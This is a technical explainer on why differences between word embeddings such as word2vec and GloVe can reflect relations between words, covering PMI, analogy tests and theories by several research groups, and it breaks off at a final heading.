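# What Differences Between Word Embeddings Encode, and Why the Relation Behind Them Is Hard to Recover

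## What are word embeddings and vector offsets?

A word embedding is a vector, typically of 100 to 500 numbers, that represents a word. A program learns embeddings from text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words used in similar contexts, such as *cat* and *dog*, end up with similar vectors. Embeddings came into wide use in the 2010s for tasks such as search and text classification. The difference between two words' vectors often behaves like the relation between the words, although nobody trained embeddings to have this property. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector close to the one for *queen*.

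### How a program learns a vector for each word

The program learns word embeddings from a large body of text, or corpus, without labels or definitions. It goes through the corpus one word at a time and takes the words within a few positions on either side as that word's context words. In "the king wore a golden crown", with a window of two positions on each side, the context words of *golden* are *wore*, *a* and *crown*.

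In 2013, Google released word2vec, a software package that made this kind of training fast enough to run on billions of words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced the two designs behind it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The continuous bag-of-words design (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of the vectors for the words around it. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

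Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word: $v_w$ for the word $w$ in the middle position, and $v'_c$ for the word $c$ as somebody else's context. Later the same year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added a training method called negative sampling. For each real pair of a word $w$ and a context word $c$, the program draws $k$ other words $n_1, \dots, n_k$ at random and nudges the vectors so as to increase

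$$\log \sigma(v_w \cdot v'_c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v_w \cdot v'_{n_i}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The dot product $v_w \cdot v'_c$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term rises as the dot product of the real pair rises, and the sum over the random words rises as their dot products with $v_w$ fall. In effect, the program learns to distinguish a word's actual neighbours from randomly chosen words. Two to five random words per real pair are enough for a large corpus, while 5 to 20 help with a small one. After training, users generally keep the vectors $v_w$ as the embeddings and ignore the context vectors.

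GloVe, a method from Stanford, reaches a similar result by counting first. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tabulate $X_{ij}$, the number of times word $j$ occurs in the context of word $i$ across the whole corpus. They then look for word vectors $w_i$, context vectors $\tilde w_j$ and one extra number per word (a bias, $b_i$ or $\tilde b_j$) such that

$$w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j \approx \log X_{ij}.$$

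The fit minimises weighted squared error. Word pairs that occur together at least 100 times get full weight, rarer pairs get less, and pairs that never occur together get none.

### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because a word like *the* turns up next to nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

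$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\cdot |D|}{\#(w)\cdot \#(c)}.$$

Here $\#$ stands for a count and $|D|$ for the total number of word-context pairs in the corpus.

Take an invented corpus of 10,000 such pairs, in which *ice* is the word in 100 pairs and *cold* is the context in 200. If the two were independent, we would expect them to occur together in 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 pairs. If they actually occur together in 16 pairs, eight times as many, the PMI is log 8, or about 2.08. Suppose *the* is the context in 2,000 pairs, 20 of them with *ice*. That count is higher than the one for *cold*, but it equals the count expected by chance, so the PMI is log 1 = 0. Suppose *tax* is the context in 400 pairs, only one of them with *ice*. The count expected by chance is four, so the PMI is log ¼, or about −1.39.

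Imagine a table with a row for every word, a column for every context word, and the PMI of the two in each cell. To factorise this table is to find a short vector for every row and every column such that the dot product of the two vectors gives back the number in the cell. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling does this without ever building the table. They treated each dot product as a quantity free to take any value, set the derivative of the training objective to zero, and found that the best value is

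$$v_w \cdot v'_c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own value, and in practice they do not. The vocabulary in Levy and Goldberg's experiments had 189,533 words, or about 36 billion word-context pairs, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a separate value for each pair. Training instead produces an approximation that gives more weight to frequent pairs. With $k = 5$, the objective of the model trained with 100 dimensions was 39.3% away from the optimum, compared with 7.13% for the model with 1,000 dimensions.

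GloVe fits nearly the same table. The logarithm of a count equals the PMI plus terms that each depend on only one word, and GloVe's biases can absorb those terms. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe GloVe as focusing on the PMI matrix, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses that matrix in its theoretical analysis. For most purposes, an embedding is a compressed version of a word's row of PMI values.

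### Similarity, relations and offsets

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of two vectors ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) have a cosine of 1.

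A relation, such as capital-of or plural-of, is a named link between the words in an ordered pair. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, used 79 relations, including object and component (*car*, *engine*), cause and effect (*joke*, *laughter*) and reversal (*buy*, *sell*).

The offset of a word pair is the embedding of the second word minus the embedding of the first. For the pair (*France*, *Paris*) it is $v_{\text{Paris}} - v_{\text{France}}$, and swapping the words flips its sign. An offset has the same number of dimensions as the embeddings. Every pair of words has one, including pairs like *tax* and *banana* that have no obvious relation.

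The parallelogram model is the hypothesis that word pairs in the same relation have equal offsets, so that the four words of two such pairs form the corners of a parallelogram. Real offsets are never exactly equal, so researchers measure how close they come. Chen and colleagues tried both cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two offsets, and Euclidean distance, which also depends on their lengths. The model is still standard in teaching. The university lecture *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) presents relations as directions in the space, with *grape* − *vine* + *tree* ≈ *apple* as its example.

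### The analogy test

The analogy test turns the parallelogram model into a quiz. Given the pair $a$, $a^*$ and a third word $b$, the program must find the word $b^*$ that is to $b$ as $a^*$ is to $a$. It adds the offset to $b$ and returns the nearest word in the vocabulary $V$:

$$\hat b^* = \underset{x \,\in\, V \setminus \{a,\, a^*,\, b\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos\left(v_x,\; v_b + v_{a^*} - v_a\right).$$

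The answer counts as correct if $\hat b^*$ is the expected word. The program excludes the three input words from the search, which affects the scores considerably.

Invented two-dimensional vectors show the arithmetic. Let *man* be (1, 3), *woman* (3, 1) and *king* (3, 6). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2). Adding it to *king* gives the target point (5, 4). Suppose the vocabulary also contains *queen* at (6, 4) and *prince* at (2, 5).

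| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 4) | In the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 3) | 0.840 | no, input |
| woman | (3, 1) | 0.938 | no, input |
| king | (3, 6) | 0.908 | no, input |
| queen | (6, 4) | 0.996 | yes |
| prince | (2, 5) | 0.870 | yes |

The answer is *queen*, although the parallelogram is not exact, since the offset from *king* to *queen* is (3, −2) rather than (2, −2). *Queen* is still the answer as long as no other word is closer to the target. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and no single dimension has to represent anything like sex or rank.

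### From mammals to word2vec

The idea comes from psychology and is forty years older than word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people store some concepts as points in a space, and that the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point C + B − A. The closer an option is to that point, the more likely people are to choose it. Their first illustration placed kinship terms at the corners of a cube. With *son* at (0, 0, 0), *daughter* at (0, 0, 1) and *uncle* at (1, 1, 0), the ideal answer to "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" is at (1, 1, 1), the position of *aunt*.

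To test this properly, they used a space built by the psychologist Nancy Henley. Her participants had rated how different 30 mammals were from one another, and a scaling program had turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students then ranked four possible answers to each of 30 analogies between mammals. They ranked the option nearest the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

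In another experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson taught students about imaginary animals using only analogies. One was the "bof", placed between the elephant and the camel. When the students later rated how different a bof was from each real mammal, their ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances in the space. This is good evidence that the rule describes how people handle this set of concepts. But Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not think it covered everything, and pointed out that hierarchical relations have no obvious place in such a space. For example, it is unclear where among the mammals the word *animal* would go.

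Chen and colleagues recount that little came of the proposal for decades. Then, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that the same arithmetic worked on vectors that a neural network had learned from text. The network was a recurrent language model, which reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. They did not train it on relations like the one between "king" and "queen", or collect similarity ratings. They also compiled a set of grammatical analogy questions.

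The first word2vec paper, by Mikolov and colleagues, followed with a larger test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. They listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations, then combined the pairs within each list to make questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym of the expected word is marked wrong. Accuracy was 24.6% with vectors from a recurrent network and 65.6% with the best skip-gram model, which had 1,000 dimensions and was trained on 6 billion words. A year later, GloVe reached 75.0% with 300 dimensions and 42 billion words of training text. These early results are why so many people came to think of offsets as relations.

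### Applying an offset and reading an offset

We can apply an offset by adding it to another word's vector to find the fourth word of an analogy. We can also read an offset, which means naming the relation it stands for from its numbers alone. For $v_{\text{Paris}} - v_{\text{France}}$, the correct answer would be the relation between a country and its capital.

The analogy test measures whether a program can complete an analogy, not whether it can name the relation. The program takes three words and returns one word, without ever producing a name for the relation. The test file sorts its questions under headings such as "Currency" and "Past tense", but people wrote those headings, and the formula doesn't use them. When Mikolov and colleagues give examples of the relations their vectors capture, they label each relation with a sample pair. They list Italy and Rome under "France - Paris",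 and Germany and bratwurst under "Japan - sushi". Readers supply "capital" or "typical food" from their own knowledge.

Applying an offset does not require the relation to have a name. Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew their animals at random, which produced problems like "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", with *cow* as the best of the four answers. English has no word for the relation between a rat and a pig, but the students could still answer such questions because they only had to apply the difference between the first two animals to the third.

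Identifying the relation behind a vector offset requires a set of candidate relations and a way to match the vector to one of them, not just a search for the nearest word. More than one relation may be correct. For example, Paris is the capital of France, its largest city, and the seat of its government. Subtracting one word's embedding from the other's gives the same vector for all three relations.

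## Why can subtracting two word vectors capture a relation?

An embedding is roughly a compressed list of log probabilities, and subtracting logarithms means dividing the probabilities. The offset between two words therefore reflects which context words become more or less likely when one word replaces the other. If this replacement changes the probabilities in the same way for two pairs of words, their offsets match. This follows from simple algebra, but it is harder to explain why *man* and *king* should differ in their contexts in the same way as *woman* and *queen*, and researchers have given several answers.

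### The difference between two PMI rows

Dividing the top and bottom of the PMI fraction by $P(w)$ turns it into a ratio of two chances, that of finding the context word $c$ near $w$ and that of finding $c$ near any word at all:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

Now subtract the PMI for *man* from the PMI for *king*. The term $p(c)$ occurs in both and cancels:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c) = \log \frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{man})}.$$

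There is one such number for every context word. It is positive if the context word is more common near *king*, negative if it is more common near *man*, and zero if it is equally common near both. Here are some invented counts, out of every 10,000 context words:

| Context word | Near *man* | Near *king* | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 1 | 32 | 32 | 3.47 |
| he | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
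| tall | 16 | 4 | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| Luther | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.08 |

Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* removes what the two words have in common, in this case being male. *He* is common near both words, so it cancels. *Throne* remains because it distinguishes a king from other men. *Luther* also remains, but only because the corpus mentions Martin Luther King.

The change in the distribution of context words from one word of a pair to the other is the pair's context shift. The column of log ratios is the context shift from *man* to *king*, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 words it would have 100,000 entries. An embedding has only a few hundred numbers, but we can still get approximate log ratios from it. The dot product of a word vector and a context vector is close to their PMI minus $\log k$, and $\log k$ cancels in the subtraction:

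$$(v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}}) \cdot v'_c \approx \log \frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{man})}.$$

So an offset is a compressed profile of contrasting contexts, without the name of a relation. A reader who knows what kings are can tell that *throne* is in the column above because of royalty and *Luther* because King is also a surname, but the numbers don't include that distinction. There is also only one such profile for *man* and *king*, however many relations hold between them.

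### When two offsets are equal

Suppose *throne*, *he* and *tall* change in frequency by the same factors from *woman* to *queen* as from *man* to *king*. The two profiles then agree on those three words. They disagree on *Luther*. It is no more common near *queen* than near *woman*, so its entry is 0 in that profile, compared with 2.08 in the profile for *man* and *king*. The more entries agree, the closer the two offsets are.

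Pennington and colleagues, who developed GloVe, conjectured that an analogy holds when the ratios agree for every context word. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. The proof is short. If

$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{man})} = \frac{p(c \mid \text{queen})}{p(c \mid \text{woman})}$$

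for every $c$, then both offsets have the same dot product with every context vector. The difference between the two offsets therefore has a dot product of zero with every context vector. As long as the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the offsets are equal. The same steps work in reverse: equal offsets imply equal ratios.

This tells us exactly what a parallelogram means in terms of text. It does not tell us why text should produce one.

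### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from the idea that a word can stand in for a group of other words. *King*, for example, roughly means *man* and *royal* together. They define this in terms of contexts: *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the words found near *king* have about the same distribution as the words found wherever *man* and *royal* occur together. The paraphrase error measures how far this fails for each context word:

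$$\rho_c = \log \frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{man}, \text{royal})}.$$

If *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*}, we might expect the PMI values of *man* and *royal* to add up to those of *king*. But adding PMI values means multiplying probabilities, and this gives the probability of two words occurring together only if they are independent. *Man* and *royal* may not be, so two more terms are needed:

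$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c) = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c) + \mathrm{PMI}(\text{royal},c) + \rho_c + \sigma_c - \tau,$$

$$\sigma_c = \log \frac{p(\text{man}, \text{royal} \mid c)}{p(\text{man} \mid c)\,p(\text{royal} \mid c)}, \qquad \tau = \log \frac{p(\text{man}, \text{royal})}{p(\text{man})\,p(\text{royal})}.$$

The term $\tau$ is a single number that measures how much more often *man* and *royal* occur together than chance would predict. The term $\sigma_c$ measures the same thing among passages that contain the context word $c$, so it has a separate value for each $c$. Both are zero if the two words are independent.

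Allen and Hospedales then treat the paraphrase as a word transformation, in which adding *royal* turns *man* into *king*. They allow subtraction by letting both sides of a paraphrase contain several words, since subtracting a word from one side is the same as adding it to the other, as in algebra. A transformation from *man* to *king* is then any choice of added and subtracted words that makes the two sides paraphrase each other.

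This gives them a definition of analogy: "man is to king as woman is to queen" holds if the same added and subtracted words turn *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*. One choice always works for the first pair, namely to add *king* and subtract *man*. Applying the same choice to the second pair means that {*woman*, *king*} has to paraphrase {*queen*, *man*}. The parallelogram follows, with error terms:

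$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c) = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c) + \mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},c) + \rho_c + (\sigma_c - \sigma^*_c) - (\tau - \tau^*).$$

Here $\rho_c$ compares the contexts where *queen* and *man* co-occur with those where *king* and *woman* co-occur. The terms $\sigma_c$ and $\tau$ measure dependence between *woman* and *king*, and the starred terms measure it between *queen* and *man*. Each term cancels with its starred counterpart if the two pairs of words are about equally dependent. If we assume that compressing the long PMI lists into short embeddings preserves sums, multiplying by a matrix gives the corresponding equation for the embeddings.

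The equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, because the error terms account for any difference. It explains analogies only with the further claim that, in a real analogy, the paraphrase error is small and the dependence terms nearly cancel.

Allen and Hospedales also point out that the converse does not hold. Vectors can form a good parallelogram even when the words do not paraphrase each other. Compressing tens of thousands of numbers into a few hundred discards most of the possible differences between two PMI lists, and a large error can fall entirely within the discarded part.

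### Do the paraphrases hold in real text?

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) measured the error terms in text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, using analogies from BATS, a standard collection of analogy questions. For *man*, *king*, *woman* and *queen*, the account requires passages in which *king* and *woman* occur together. With a context window of five words, only 16% of the word pairs that the BATS analogies require ever occurred together, so the error terms are undefined for the other 84%.

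For the analogies they could measure, Fournier and Dunbar ranked the right pair of words against other pairs by how well each paraphrased the right pair's partner. The 10,000 most frequent words in the corpus make 100 million possible pairs. If paraphrase explains the analogy, {*queen*, *man*} should be one of the pairs closest to {*king*, *woman*}. But the right pair's average rank was between 727,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the type of analogy, while a random pair would rank about 50 millionth on average. The dependence terms did not cancel either, and together they were three to nine times as large as the paraphrase error.

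Allen and Hospedales had anticipated the missing counts. Their theory is about the true probabilities that words occur together, and they assume a corpus and a window large enough that none of these is zero. Counts of three words in a small corpus are also noisy, which probably inflates some of Fournier and Dunbar's errors. But Fournier and Dunbar trained their own embeddings on the same corpus with the same five-word window, and these scored as well as expected on the BATS analogies. If training can produce the parallelogram from text in which *king* and *woman* rarely appear together, the contexts they share probably don't produce it.

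The objection doesn't affect the log-ratio result, because we only need to know which words occur near each of the four words separately to compare the shift from *man* to *king* with the shift from *woman* to *queen*.

### The csPMI theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues took a geometric route. In a parallelogram, opposite sides have equal length. They therefore looked for a text statistic that corresponds to the distance between two word vectors, and found the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

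$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y).$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, the squared distance between the vectors of $x$ and $y$ falls in a straight line as their csPMI rises. The theorem states that a set of word pairs shares exactly one offset if and only if three conditions hold:

- Every pair has the same csPMI, so that csPMI(*man*, *king*) = csPMI(*woman*, *queen*).
- For any two pairs, the first words have the same csPMI as the second words, so that csPMI(*man*, *woman*) = csPMI(*king*, *queen*).
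- The PMI rows of the four words lie in one plane.

These conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient, because a flat four-sided figure whose sides cross can also have equal opposite sides.

The assumptions are strong. The word vectors have to reproduce the PMI table exactly and span the whole embedding space. Every word in the analogy has to be equally likely to recur near itself, so a second *king* must be as likely near *king* as a second *man* is near *man*. The context vectors also have to be a scaled copy of the word vectors. Allen and Hospedales had already objected to treating the two sets of vectors as equal, because that would require a PMI table without negative eigenvalues, and the tables of real corpora have them. Their objection also applies to scaled copies.

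Real embeddings meet the conditions only loosely, but they show the expected pattern. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated the csPMI of the word pairs behind 14 types of analogy, using counts from Wikipedia. Vector arithmetic solved fewer analogies in types where the csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. For the capitals of well-known countries, the variance was 0.345 and accuracy was 95.4%. For currencies, the variance was 4.008 and accuracy was 9.2%. Frequency may explain part of this difference, since a country and its capital typically occurred together more than 3,400 times, and a country and its currency only 19 times. Family terms were one exception to the pattern, with a variance of 2.897 but an accuracy of 83.6%. Across randomly chosen word pairs, csPMI had a correlation of about −0.5 with squared distance, which accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

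The theorem also implies that analogies are less likely to hold when their words are ambiguous. The csPMI of *open* and *closed* reflects every sense of both words, as does that of *high* and *low*, so the two values are unlikely to match even if they would match for the relevant senses alone.

Korchinski and colleagues discuss an experiment that raises a further difficulty. Researchers deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*, or *man* and *woman*, and then trained embeddings on the remaining text. The analogies still worked, even though the words in these pairs no longer occurred together and their csPMI therefore had no finite value. The theorem describes the co-occurrence counts that an exact parallelogram would imply, but the parallelogram evidently doesn't depend on the counts for those pairs.

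### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain the experiment by assuming that each word is a bundle of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. Two words occur together more often than chance if they agree on an attribute and less often if they disagree. Each attribute has its own effect, and the effects multiply:

$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \prod_{k=1}^{d} P^{(k)}\!\left(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\right).$$

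Here $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, either +1 or −1, and $P^{(k)}$ is a table of four factors, one for each combination of values. PMI is the logarithm of this product, so the attributes' effects add in the PMI table.

Suppose there are just two attributes, royal and male, and that agreeing on either one multiplies the rate of co-occurrence by 1.5, while disagreeing multiplies it by 0.5. Take *prince*, which is royal and male, as the context word:

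| Word | Royal | Male | Product | PMI with *prince* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| king | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| woman | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| queen | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

With a royal context word, PMI rises by 1.10 (log 3) from *man* to *king* and by the same amount from *woman* to *queen*. With any other context word, it falls by 1.10 in both pairs. The male attribute affects both words of a pair equally, so it cancels when we subtract. The differences match for every context word, so the two offsets are equal.

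The example also shows why embeddings should use logarithms. Without them, the rise would be 1.5 for the first pair (2.25 − 0.75) and 0.5 for the second (0.75 − 0.25). When Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings from Wikipedia counts, those based on logarithms solved more analogies than those based on the raw ratios.

This model also explains why analogies survive the deletion of sentences. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and the PMI table has 65,536 entries. Deleting every pair that differs only in one chosen attribute, such as *king* and *queen*, changes only 256 entries. The other 65,280 still reflect the attribute, because *king* and *queen* still differ in how often they occur near *he*, *beard* or *duchess*. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this with Wikipedia counts. When they set the entries for all the pairs in a type of analogy to zero, accuracy hardly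 fell.

The model also doesn't need a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added random noise to what remained. The analogies were still almost always correct, as long as the embedding had at least as many dimensions as attributes.

The model predicts that offsets match when two pairs differ in the same attributes and each attribute acts independently of the others. Real attributes surely interact to some extent. For instance, if being royal changed the contexts of women more than those of men, the two offsets would differ. The model also doesn't explain where the attributes come from, and it can't represent a word like *bank*, which belongs to several bundles of attributes at once. It identifies attributes only by number, and "royal" is a label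 we added.

### Which directions word2vec learns first

In the attribute model, every attribute gets its own direction in the embedding. A real embedding has room for only a few hundred directions, far fewer than the PMI table contains, so training has to leave most of them out. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which ones it keeps. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation that they could solve exactly, and found that training on it amounts to factorising the table

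$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of words $i$ and $j$ occurring together and $P_i P_j$ is what it would be by chance. For pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, $M^\star$ is nearly the same as PMI. For extreme pairs it is not. In the invented corpus from the previous section, *ice* and *cold* occur together 16 times against an expected 2, which gives a PMI of 2.08 and an $M^\star$ of 1.56. For two words that never occur together, PMI is minus infinity, whereas $M^\star$ is −2.

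Karkada and colleagues built 200-dimensional embeddings from 2 billion words of Wikipedia in several ways and ran the standard analogy test on each. Word2vec scored 68.0%, and a direct factorisation of $M^\star$ scored 66.3%. A direct least-squares factorisation of PMI scored only 8.4%, because it used most of its capacity to fit word pairs that rarely or never occur together. The log ratio is still the right way to understand an offset, but a usable embedding has to give less weight to the most extreme ratios.

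The embedding picks up the directions of $M^\star$ one at a time, starting with the strongest. Each direction is an eigenvector, a pattern that gives every word a score, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. If training starts from very small random vectors, a direction emerges after a time of about

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\lambda}{s^2},$$

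where $s^2$ is its tiny initial size. With $s^2 = 0.0001$, a direction with $\lambda = 10$ emerges after 1.15 units of time, and one with $\lambda = 5$ after 2.16. On Wikipedia, the strongest three directions corresponded to broad topics: biography, government and geography. Later directions were about things like warfare or Britain, and by the hundredth Karkada and colleagues could no longer see a theme.

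Karkada and colleagues collected the offsets of about 30 word pairs in one relation and found that each offset behaved like a shared vector plus random noise. The shared vector lay mostly along a handful of the strong directions, so no single direction stood for a relation such as past tense. For verb forms such as *went* and *going*, several of these directions related to history or change over time.

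Offsets match best at an intermediate number of dimensions, because added dimensions first capture more of the part the offsets share and then mostly noise. Relations whose shared part stood out more clearly from the noise also had higher analogy scores. But the score can stay high while the offsets become less alike, because added dimensions also move the words further apart. *Tokyo* may still be the nearest word to *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* even though the sum lands further from it than before.

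The theory starts from the co-occurrence table, so it can't explain why some relations leave a strong shared signal in the table and others leave a weak one. It also assumes that each word has the same vector as a word and as a context, which is not how people normally train word2vec.

### Months, years and taxonomies

Many differences between words are not a matter of yes or no. Months have positions in the year, and historical years have positions on a timeline. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends the theory to such cases, starting from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are. January and February occur together about as often, relative to chance, as July and August. From this symmetry alone, the paper proves that the months lie on a closed loop. In its two strongest directions the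 loop is a circle:

$$\text{position of month } m \;\propto\; \left(\cos(30^\circ m),\ \sin(30^\circ m)\right).$$

On this circle, the offset from each month to the next has the same length, but its direction turns by 30 degrees each time. The offset from January to February is perpendicular to the one from April to May and points the opposite way to the one from July to August. So "the month after" is a regular relation, but its offsets don't match. They can't match in any embedding that gives the months different vectors. The twelve offsets lead from January back to January, so they add up to zero. If they were equal, each would have to be zero, and all the months would have the same vector.

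Years behave differently. A timeline doesn't loop back to its start, so their vectors lie along an open curve. This curve bends in many directions, so the offset for "ten years later" changes gradually from one period to another. But the paper proves that a linear formula can recover a year's date from its vector with good accuracy. Every ten-year offset therefore has about the same component along one direction, even though the full offsets differ.

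As with *king* and *queen*, the pattern doesn't depend on the words occurring together. The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings after every co-occurrence between two months was removed. Words such as *ski* and *beach* also vary with the seasons, and the months' co-occurrences with them are enough to put the months in order.

Taxonomies are a third case. WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, places *owl* under *bird*, *bird* under *animal* and *animal* under *organism*. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in this tree. They proved that, if co-occurrence depends only on this distance, the strongest directions, taken in order, separate broad branches before narrow ones.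 Among organisms, the first direction gives all the words a similar score, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. In tests on thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet, the directions matched this order much better than they did when the trees' labels were shuffled.

We can use the theory to work out whether "is a kind of" has a constant offset. In the idealised version, the dot product of two word vectors depends only on the number of steps between the words, and for organisms Nava and Wyart fitted it as $f(n) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235n}$. *Bird* and *fish* are each one step from *animal* and two steps from each other. The cosine between the offsets *bird* → *animal* and *fish* → *animal* is therefore

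$$\frac{f(0) - 2f(1) + f(2)}{2f(0) - 2f(1)} \approx 0.35.$$

Even this modest similarity exists only because both offsets end at *animal*. The cosine between *bird* → *animal* and *flower* → *plant*, which share no word, is 0.03, so the offsets are almost perpendicular. Moving from *bird* to *animal* mostly removes what distinguishes birds from fish, which has little to do with what distinguishes flowers from trees.

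Ambiguous words remain a problem for the newer accounts. Nava and Wyart tested only words with a single sense among the candidates, and the plot of the months with their co-occurrences removed leaves out *May*, which is also a common verb.

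## Does solving an analogy show that the offset encodes the relation?

Solving an analogy only partly shows that the offset encodes the relation. The program returns the permitted word nearest to a point, and a word can be nearest for reasons that have little to do with the offset. The two words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*, are often already close together, and the program is not allowed to return any of the three words in the question. Analogy scores therefore overstate how regular offsets are. Researchers who measured the offsets themselves found that they were clearly regular for grammatical relations such as plurals, but only faintly regular for most relations of meaning.

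### Three similarities in one sum

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the analogy test adds up three separate similarities. Suppose every word vector has length 1, as in the experiments of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. The cosine between a candidate $x$ and the target point is then

$$\cos(v_x,\; v_b + v_{a^*} - v_a) = \frac{v_x \cdot v_b + v_x \cdot v_{a^*} - v_x \cdot v_a}{\|v_b + v_{a^*} - v_a\|}.$$

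The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine, so the program simply picks the word with the highest value of

$$\cos(v_x, v_b) + \cos(v_x, v_{a^*}) - \cos(v_x, v_a).$$

For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the analogy method scores each candidate word by its similarity to *king*, plus its similarity to *woman*, minus its similarity to *man*. The offset contributes the last two terms. The first term measures only similarity to *king*, and it can outweigh the other two.

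Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The expected answer is *Iraq*, but the program returned *Mosul*, another Iraqi city.

| Candidate | Similarity to *Baghdad* (added) | Similarity to *England* (added) | Similarity to *London* (subtracted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 0.631 | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Mosul | 0.755 | 0.130 | 0.141 |

*Iraq* scores higher than *Mosul* on the two offset terms, but only by 0.034 in total. *Mosul* is closer to *Baghdad* by 0.124, so it has the higher overall score.

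In this case, closeness to $b$ produced a wrong answer, but it can also produce a right one. If the expected word is already the nearest neighbour of $b$, adding almost any offset to $b$ will give the right answer, as long as the offset doesn't move the result closer to another word.

To balance the terms better, Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two similarities that the test adds and divided by the one it subtracts. This put *Iraq* ahead of *Mosul* and raised accuracy on Google's analogy questions from 62.7% to 66.7%. But 39% of the remaining errors on their two sets of questions came from the program giving the same wrong answer to at least ten questions about one relation, which they call default behaviour. It gave *Fresno* as the answer to 82 questions about American cities and states, apparently because *Fresno* is close to city names in general.

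### How far a program gets without the offset

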